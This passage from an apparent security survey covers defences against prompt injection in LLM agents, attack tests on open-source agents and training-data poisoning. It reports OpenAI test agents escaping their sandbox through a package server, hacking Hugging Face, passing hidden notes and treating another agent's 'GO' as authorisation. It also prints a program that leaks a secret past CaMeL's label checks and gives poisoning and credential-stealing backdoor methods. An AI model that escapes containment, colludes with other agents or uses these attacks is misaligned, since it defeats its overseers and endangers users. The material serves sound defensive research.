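Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against a simple agent. With a defence that has the model discard the tools it won't need before it starts, 20 succeeded. With FIDES but its checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following instructions inside it. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against any agent.

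These counts come from manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted some successes because the software had blocked the call or the policy allowed the action, and others because the attack only changed some text. Discounting text changes is fair because FIDES doesn't claim to protect text, but it means that an attack that distorted a summary would be discounted too.

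The result also depends on correct labels. To get a clear baseline, the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without opening the untrusted payment descriptions, the agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The checks allowed this because the amounts were labelled trusted. But anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so at a real bank a stranger could trigger the password change by sending a large payment.

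The table shows the share of tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack, and the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
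| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion drops sharply, from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Adding the checks to a simple agent instead lowers it further, to 42%. Costa and colleagues also report a drop of only 6.3%, but that figure is for a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the checks turned off. The same comparison with GPT-4o gives a drop of 23.7 percentage points.

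Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In other cases the model caused avoidable problems, for example by fetching an untrusted list of Slack channels when the user had already named the channel. Better models make fewer of these mistakes. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, so a current one would probably fail fewer tasks, but it would still fail those the policy rules out.

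### Leaks where label tracking stops

Labels protect data only as far as the software tracks them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in CaMeL, a well-known agent design in which the model writes a program and an interpreter tracks the labels of its values. Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that tests the balance and sends an email if the test succeeds. A program like this one gets past it:

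```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to False and gives it a secret label. The program then skips `rich = False`, so `rich` stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `tmp` stays True, `rich` becomes False, and no email goes out. Either way, `rich` reveals the secret while its label remains public, because the interpreter updates a label only when the program runs the assignment. Fenton described this trick in 1974.

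Another gap is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that has the model try again when the policy blocks a program. Nothing tracks labels in that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Leaking a single bit would be tolerable, but an attacker who can keep the loop running can extract the whole secret. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it trusted.

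Their alternative is LLMbda, the agent language mentioned earlier. The whole agent, including its retry loop, is a program in this language, and every value carries a label. LLMbda stops any program that is about to change public data because of a secret, which rules out the trick with `rich`. The researchers proved noninterference for all programs in the language, including those the model writes while the agent is running. They wrote the proof in Lean, a system that checks every step of a mathematical proof by computer. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and the proof applies to it directly, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the proven design.

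The guarantee allows one kind of leak, because a secret may affect whether a run finishes. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the chances that each fails to finish. Garby and colleagues prove that

Δ ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two runs' probabilities for each public outcome. If the software stops both runs 2% of the time, Δ is at most 0.02. If both always finish, Δ is zero and the public outcomes reveal nothing about the secret.

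The agent, Randori, also needed a safe way to correct its mistakes, since an error message can contain untrusted data. It tests its program on artificial data until the program works, and only then runs it on the real data.

### Why attacks succeeded despite the proof

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, using 16 tasks, 9 attacks on each task, 3 models and 3 repetitions. The attacker succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 attacked runs. In 873 of the runs, the program for the user's task contained no tool the attack could have used, so making the plan in advance was enough to stop it. Only the other 423 runs tested the labels.

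Both successes were the same attack on the same task, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. The agent's program contained an endorsement, an explicit command to relabel untrusted data as trusted. Without the endorsement, the software would have blocked both the attack and the genuine payment.

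The proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that untrusted data can't influence a trusted result except through an endorsement, and here there was one. Labels don't record whether a bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers met the same case and placed it outside their threat model. They regard such cases as the limit of what information-flow control can do. That seems right about labels, but the agent as a whole could do better. If the payment tool required the user's approval for the first payment to any new account, the attack would probably have failed without anyone having to teach a model to recognise fake bills.

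The proof also holds only if developers label each source correctly and put checks on every tool that matters. It treats the tools as part of the program, so it doesn't cover a real bank's software. LLMbda doesn't prevent a model from endorsing everything it reads. An assessor who receives such a proof should therefore ask for a list of the endorsements and of the sources labeled as trusted.

The proof still guarantees that if a program contains no endorsements, even a model that an attacker completely controls can't do more than the tools' checks allow. It also guarantees that endorsing a stranger's data as trusted can't turn secret data into public data, so the fake bill could redirect a payment but couldn't also make the agent reveal data labelled secret.

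CaMeL's results show why the checks are needed even when the model writes its program in advance. In one task, the agent had to follow a file's instructions exactly. With the checks off, CaMeL's model sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction and ran whichever tool it named. The program was fixed before the agent opened the file, but whoever had written the file controlled what the program did, and two attacks that should have been impossible succeeded.

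### When the next step depends on what a stranger wrote

CaMeL's checks can also reduce the number of tasks it completes. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 32 of 48 banking runs with its checks off and 18 with them on. Randori completed 36 with its checks on, though it enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and can make endorsements. When the researchers removed endorsements, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a similar system written in the programming language Haskell, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

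Separation limits an agent most when it has to read something before it can know what to do next, and has little effect when the user's request already determines the steps. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer write a better query after seeing that the first results don't answer the question.

Restricting the information that reaches the privileged model can recover some of these tasks. For example, an employee might say, "If anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar." In the design of Costa and colleagues, the quarantined model checks for such a request and passes only a yes or no to the privileged model. If the result is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A malicious email can create a false appointment but can't make the assistant do anything else.

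A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or 3 bits for 8 options. That leaves no room for an instruction in ordinary language. But one bit can still do a lot of harm if it decides whether to delete a mailbox, so a policy has to consider what each answer can trigger as well as its size. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their experiments. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

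Exceptions are easier to review if each one applies to a single detail of a single action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, applies this idea to programming agents. Such an agent may need to read an error log, which an attacker can influence, to find out which file to repair. Trusted code checks that the file name in the log is valid, then allows it to be used only to specify that file. The log's contents can't determine which tool the agent uses, whether the change is marked as approved or whether the agent tries again.

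Even with a correct file name, the repair may be unsafe, because the new code could do anything. The software therefore works out the exact changes the repair would make to the project, and trusted code approves or rejects them. If anything changes after that, the approval no longer applies.

Santos-Grueiro ran 400 programming tasks and recorded no action that bypassed the checks. The agents completed 231 safely. In 73 others, the software couldn't interpret the model's output, and in 61 the proposed change wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, the agent made an authorised change that didn't solve the problem.

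The most flexible exception is to ask a person for approval, and many commercial agents do this before any consequential action. People who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Even a careful person can miss private data that an attacker has hidden in an outgoing email as invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking an email is much harder for someone using the assistant by voice.

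Labels can reduce the number of requests for human approval, because the software has to ask only when a call fails the policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they required protected agents to work without any human approval but compared them with unprotected agents that would, in practice, need someone to approve nearly everything they did. Kolluri and colleagues instead count the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a simple agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19.

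Prudentia adds planning to FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its model the policy, so the model often opens variables unnecessarily and then can't act without approval. Prudentia gives its model both the policy and the label of the model's input, and requires the model to explain why it needs to open a variable and list the actions it will take afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the list once instead of giving ten approvals.

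With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the simple agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). On another benchmark, where agents post comments or vote on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. Those tasks suit the method unusually well because the agent never has to read untrusted text to know what to do.

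Endorsing the whole to-do list at once gives the employee only one chance to notice an item written by an attacker. If the employee misses it, the assistant carries it out without asking. People probably read one list more carefully than ten separate pop-ups, but the experiments can't confirm this because they assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work. At a minimum, the screen should show who wrote the text and which actions an endorsement would allow.

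### Choosing a pattern by task

If an agent can choose all its steps before it reads anything a stranger could have written, it should. The designer can then ask whether the result has to include the stranger's text or whether a short answer about it is enough, since a short answer gives an attacker far less to work with. The table applies this approach to some common tasks. The extra protections are suggestions, and a designer can combine several patterns in one system.

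| Task | Pattern | What an attacker can still do | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a known set of customer requests | Action-selector | Ask for any action on the list | Check the customer's identity before each action |
| Sorting files or screening job applications | Map-reduce | Get their own document misclassified | Allow only answers from a short list |
| Sending today's schedule to a named person | Plan-then-execute | Change the text of the message | Fix the recipient in the plan |
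| Summarising mail, or booking travel | Dual LLM or code-then-execute, with labels | Distort the text or details that the agent passes on | Process each source separately |
| Quoting a price to a customer | Context-minimization | Influence the database query | Limit what the query can return |
| Repairing software from bug reports | Dual LLM, with an exception for each detail | Get a harmful change past an incomplete check | Have a programmer review the change |
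| Following the instructions in a document | None without endorsement or approval | Order anything that the tools allow | Limit amounts and require approval for new payees |

For the email assistant, this suggests having the model write a program before it sees any mail, labeling all data, and using a separate quarantined model for each message. The software would take recipients only from the employee's request or a list the employee has approved. It would also show the employee the full text of anything addressed outside the company, including hidden characters.

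Some requests don't fit this design. If the employee says "deal with whatever's in my inbox", nobody can plan the steps in advance, because they depend on what other people wrote. The assistant can still use a quarantined model to draft a reply to each message, showing it only that message, and let the employee decide which replies to send.

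## Limiting the damage when a component is compromised

The email assistant's label checks work only if the software that runs them has no exploitable flaw and the company has labelled its sources correctly. A careful designer assumes that one of these conditions will eventually fail, imagines an attacker who chooses every word the model writes, and lists what that attacker could reach.

An attacker who compromises a component often gains far more access than the component needs. Suppose an assistant that summarises an employee's mail runs on the employee's laptop, under the employee's account, with the mail password in a settings file. An attacker who compromised the assistant could read every file on the laptop, use the password from another computer for months, and connect to anything on the company's network. Summarising mail requires almost none of this access.

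*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that still guide efforts to shorten such a list. The paper offers them because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be fine, but somebody should review it carefully.

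### Five principles from 1975

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. With an agent, the designer has to decide what counts as the job. Many products grant permissions once, at installation, so the agent always has every permission that any task might need. Granting permissions for each task is safer. For example, a request to summarise project mail for Dana would give the agent access to that mail and permission to send Dana one message.

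*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the damage by splitting the agent. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, the system starts a fresh model, gives it only the data it needs, and shuts it down afterwards, so an injected instruction disappears with that model. The component that decides which data the task needs is adaptive and can be wrong, so a firewall that follows fixed rules backs it up.

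*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. For an agent, this requires a checkpoint outside the model that examines each action when the agent requests it. The checkpoint is useless if the agent can bypass it, for example by sending mail from a command line instead of the mail tool. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that remember the results of earlier checks. An agent that relies in June on a January check approving a contractor as a recipient may send confidential mail to someone who left in March.

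*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Refusing by default makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a legitimate website off a list of allowed sites, the agent fails and the user complains, but if they leave a malicious website off a list of forbidden sites, the agent works normally and nobody notices. An agent should therefore have no access to a new tool until someone grants it, and should stop acting if the checkpoint crashes.

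*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protective parts small and simple. Ordinary use doesn't reveal flaws that allow unwanted access, because ordinary users don't attempt it. Finding them requires inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only for a small program. The checkpoint should therefore be a short piece of ordinary code with few rules, not another language model.

*Psychological acceptability* means that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly out of habit. Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to make mistakes when they have to translate what they want into a very different language. An employee can judge "may send mail to my team" much better than a list of technical permissions. Zhang and colleagues add that people tend to reject or switch off controls that are too burdensome.

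### What each limit can stop

**Isolated execution** runs code the model writes in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine, with its own files and no view of the host computer. The agent can work on copies, and the owner can delete the environment afterwards. Isolation doesn't limit what the agent does through any connection the designer leaves open.

**Short-lived, narrow credentials** replace permanent passwords. For example, the software around the model might obtain a token that can read only one mail folder and expires after 15 minutes. The software attaches the token to approved requests without showing it to the model. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, but a manipulated agent can still misuse the token before it expires, and only the narrow scope limits the damage from that misuse.

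**Limits on outgoing traffic** restrict where an agent can send data. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose that an agent start with no network access. Each task would then get a permission, which the owner could revoke, for a particular destination, type of data and purpose. A separate program running beside the agent would allow, redact or refuse each message, or ask the user. The agent couldn't change that program's rules.

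Restricting where an agent can send data doesn't stop it from telling an approved recipient too much, such as giving a restaurant-booking service someone's medical history. Tran and colleagues would therefore also check whether the data suits the recipient, using labels much like those in information-flow control. Their design is a proposal, so its drawbacks in practice are unknown.

**Spending and rate caps** put a ceiling on losses that add up. If an agent can make at most *r* payments a day, each of at most *h* euros, and the owner notices a problem within *t* days, then

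total loss ≤ r × t × h

If a component can make 10 payments a day of up to €200 each, and the account is reviewed every three days, an attacker who compromises it can take at most €6,000 between reviews. Reviewing the account daily would reduce this to €2,000, as would cutting the payment limit to a third. Rate caps also reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets, but they do little when a single action can cause most of the harm, such as leaking a contract in one email.

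Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The software can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, move deleted messages to a bin, and save each change to a document as a new version. The agent must not be able to empty the bin or shorten the delay, because an attacker who controls it would do that first. But nothing can reverse a disclosure once the recipient has read it.

**Human approval** is for actions that could do serious harm and that can't be adequately limited by a cap or undone afterwards. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *separation of privilege*, the most harmful of these would need approval from two people, just as opening a bank's safe-deposit box takes two keys held by different people.

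The table applies these limits to the email assistant. The figures are invented.

| Action | Limit | What an attacker who controls the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A token for the messages the task needs, valid for 15 minutes | Read those messages |
| Send mail to a colleague | Named or approved recipients only; 20 messages a day; a ten-minute delay | Send a misleading message to a named colleague |
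| Send mail outside the company | The employee approves the full text | Send whatever the employee fails to notice |
| Run code on a spreadsheet | A virtual machine with a copy of the file and no network | Return wrong figures |
| Delete mail | The software moves it to a bin that the assistant can't empty | Hide a message for a while |
| Change its own permissions | Not available | Nothing |

### The parts that still have to work

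All the software that enforces these limits belongs to the trusted computing base. This includes the checkpoint, the program that issues tokens, the network filter, the virtual machine software, the approval screen and the operating system kernel beneath them. The assistant's model can be left out. The checkpoint might be a few hundred lines long, but a general-purpose kernel such as Linux has tens of millions, and a serious flaw in its privileged code could let an attacker bypass the checkpoint.

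Designers have tried to shrink this base since the 1970s by moving functions out of the kernel. Pirch and colleagues point out that this only relocates the risk unless the moved functions have fewer privileges and the system controls how they interact with the core.

The seL4 kernel, which Russell and colleagues gave as an example of verified software, takes this approach about as far as anyone has. It has roughly 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers wrote a formal specification of what the kernel should do and a computer-checked proof that the code does only what the specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Further proofs, for some processors and configurations, show that one component can't read or change another's data without permission.

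The proofs assume that the processor works correctly, and the original proof also assumed that the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code were correct. The proofs don't cover timing channels, where one program learns about another by measuring how long operations take. They also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel, or whether those programs have sensible permissions. If a designer gives the assistant's mail tool permission to send contracts to strangers, seL4 will allow it to.

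A verified kernel would still help an assessor, who could concentrate on a list of permissions and a few small programs. Most agents depend on software written for ordinary operating systems, so few companies are likely to move a whole agent to seL4. It seems more realistic to run only the checkpoint and the token program on seL4.

### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Pirch and colleagues tested how well current agents apply such techniques. They compare an agent to an operating system, with the language model as an untrusted user, the software around it as the kernel, and tools as the controlled requests that a user's programs make to the kernel. They chose the most popular open-source agent in each of four groups:

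- **OpenClaw** has the most features, and had over 100 published vulnerabilities within about five months of its release.
- **IronClaw** reimplements the idea with security as a main goal.
- **Nanobot** keeps its core loop to under 6,000 lines.
- **NemoClaw**, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to a clean state before every test. They monitored file changes and network traffic through the operating system, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done. The attacks came from a malicious extension or from another person who was allowed to message the agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

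| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between extensions | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of files, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
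| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

Sandboxing worked best. The three agents that used it stopped 13 of 15 attacks on the sandbox, and the two failures came from small mistakes in how the developers applied it. Nanobot did as well as the agent designed for security, although the researchers had to turn on its sandbox, which is off by default.

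Every agent let one user obtain another user's data, and every agent sent messages to people it had no reason to contact. The first failure happened because the agents put everything into the same model input and files. Pirch and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate session and each tool call only the data it needs, which is how an operating system separates programs. They also recommend fixing the list of tools so that an extension can't replace a trusted tool, making extensions declare their permissions, and storing logs where the agent can add entries but not delete them.

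The comparison between agents directly supports sandboxing. However, none of the four agents separates its tool calls in this way, so the case for separating them rests on the analogy.

Most of the tests used an open-weight Qwen model, and Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw, where six attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.5. With OpenClaw, however, successes fell from 16 to 5. The better model helped there, though the researchers didn't adapt their attacks to it, as a real attacker would.

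### How OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped from the test environments, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to their test questions. No outsider had manipulated the agents, but containment has to work regardless of why a model makes harmful requests.

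The environments were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some tasks required extra software packages, so OpenAI let the agents reach an internally hosted package server, which had internet access to download them. The server was therefore, in effect, part of the trusted computing base, because the isolation depended on it passing on only package requests. The agents found previously unknown flaws that made it pass on other requests. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly, was blocked by the network controls, and then got out through the package server.

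OpenAI also expected most of the test runs to be independent, but many shared the package server and a single credential for it. From May, the agents used the server to leave each other notes. OpenAI reports that they needed no security flaw to do this. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about this problem in their principle of *least common mechanism*, because anything several users share is a possible path for information between them.

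On July 5, OpenAI took the server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator rights over it. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same server. Their isolation still depended on the server having no other flaws.

An internal team had already seen some of the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the tests, but they advised that there was no need to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI believes that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security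 team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the system as it stood in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so it may overstate how well the July system would have worked.

OpenAI has since built stronger isolation for code that models write. Its new network controls aim to ensure that breaking into a single workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet, which addresses the false assumption. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a fail-safe default, and the June alert might have led to a different decision under such a rule.

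METR and Redwood Research, two AI risk research organisations, published a 91-page independent analysis on the same day, focusing on how the agents worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That range excludes the warning signs in May and June and most of the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, which continued until July 19. For those periods, the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account.

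### Approval fatigue and the case against tight limits

Requiring a person to approve every request may not prevent such incidents. Pirch and colleagues note that malicious extensions can exploit people's habit of approving frequent requests without reading them and their tendency to grant more access than necessary. An extension could make harmless requests for a week, then slip in a harmful one once the user is used to clicking "yes".

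Asking for approval less often can therefore be safer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one assistant asks about all 50 of its daily actions, and the employee notices 20% of harmful requests. Another asks only about the three actions that nobody can undo, and the employee notices 80%. An attack that uses one of those three actions succeeds 80% of the time against the first assistant and 20% against the second. The second assistant is less safe only if the other 47 actions can also do serious harm, which the caps, delays and narrow permissions should prevent.

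Pressing an "always allow" button on the approval screen changes the policy for future actions, so the permission it grants should be narrow and should expire. The software can also treat an unusual number of requests as a warning and stop the task after, say, ten in an hour.

Approval also has to come through a channel that no agent can write to. During the July incident, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

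Some people will object that tight limits remove the reason for having an agent. Zhang and colleagues recall the computer security expert Robert Morris's joke that the three rules of security are not to own a computer, not to turn it on and not to use it. Pirch and colleagues accept that an agent's usefulness is closely tied to the range of things it can do. Using an assistant that needs permission for every new website may well be slower than doing the work by hand.

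An agent can have many abilities and still need only a few for any one task. A tool that checks the weather doesn't need access to private email. Isolation can also give an agent more freedom, because the owner can let it do anything to copies of the files and then approve the finished result once. NemoClaw stopped five attacks that succeeded against OpenClaw, and it did so without removing features from the agent inside. But 11 other attacks still worked, and the study didn't measure how many ordinary tasks each agent could complete. Zhang and colleagues report that their own design stayed highly useful while leaking less private data.

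These replies seem right for most office work, but they don't help with a task that needs private data, text from strangers and unrestricted communication at once. An owner who wants an agent for such a task has to accept the risk or do part of the task another way.

Limits can also backfire if the agent has no acceptable way to give up. On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training got a spreadsheet task with links it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It kept trying and eventually tried to break through the package server. In the July tests, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. An owner can support this by accepting "I don't have permission to do this" as a valid result and reviewing those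 reports for limits that are tighter than the work requires.

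## Protecting the data, weights and software the system is made from

The email assistant's threat model leaves out poisoned weights because the purchasing department checks the supplier. If that check misses an altered model, the assistant's other protections may fail. Labels stop a stranger's text from influencing an action, but an attacker who has altered the model doesn't need to send any text. Suppose someone has trained the model to upload the employee's passwords whenever the year is 2026. The model requests the upload after reading only the employee's instructions and the date, which are both trusted, so the request gets a trusted label. Testers who change strangers' emails and compare the runs won't notice the attack either. A rule about who may receive passwords could still block the upload, but only if nobody has altered the software that enforces it.

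An attacker could make such a change anywhere along the supply chain, from the web pages a developer collects to the notes an agent keeps about its user.

### How few documents it takes

Language models first learn from huge collections of web text, in a stage called pretraining, and anyone can add text to the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text planted in public comments would end up in such a collection. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three figures suggests that a planted comment would reach the collection from about 0.13% of pages.

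At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the collection would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy for a bot.

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They normally trained each size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every combination three times.

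Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the trigger sets off. The model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text.

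The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for these models would be about 600 times as much text. A possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

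The behaviour, producing gibberish, was almost harmless. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

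In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous attack, a backdoor that made an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's machines. Documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

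When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests that contained such a path. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare characters, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

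When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents in a single run with the rare characters, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. They didn't repeat this with the file paths. So 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, but there is no good evidence that so few can make an agent attack its user's computer. At Graf and colleagues' survival rate, planting 500,000 documents would take over 12 million comments, which somebody would probably notice. However, success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test any.

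### Mislabelled examples and downloaded weights

People who label training data can poison it through the labels alone, as when a supplier labels every bag that has a certain sticker as harmless. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that training which installs a trigger rule through labels is also a method of learning that rule from labels. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to reconstruct the rule.

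The defender needs both access to the weights and examples already known to contain the trigger. An airport could work out what fools the scanner only after catching enough bags with the sticker.

Many companies download a finished model instead of training one, so the publisher controls how it was trained. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) show that a dishonest publisher can train an agent to steal its users' credentials. They trained agents on pairs of conversations that differed only in the year and in one added command, which uploaded the user's credentials. When the year was 2026, the agents issued that command in at least 99.6% of cases, usually alongside the command the user wanted. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it over 90% of the time.

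Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor, but a monitor that examined each command before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. Every malicious command in the test was the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. Someone with the weights can look for the backdoor by running the model with more random sampling, which sometimes makes the hidden command appear without the trigger. Model-sharing sites can also train a clean model with the same recipe and compare the two models' weights.

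### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

These checks worked on one particular backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical check will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

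The first construction works on any classifier. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier behaves normally unless the fine details of the input contain a valid signature. Without the key, even someone who can query both the original and the altered classifier can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. This guarantee assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and it holds only against people who query the classifier. Someone who reads the weights might spot the check.

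The second construction withstands full inspection. The trainer uses the correct algorithm and the correct data, but secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts from. Let *h* be a cleanly trained classifier and *h′* a backdoored one. For every efficient test *T*, including tests that examine all the weights and training data,

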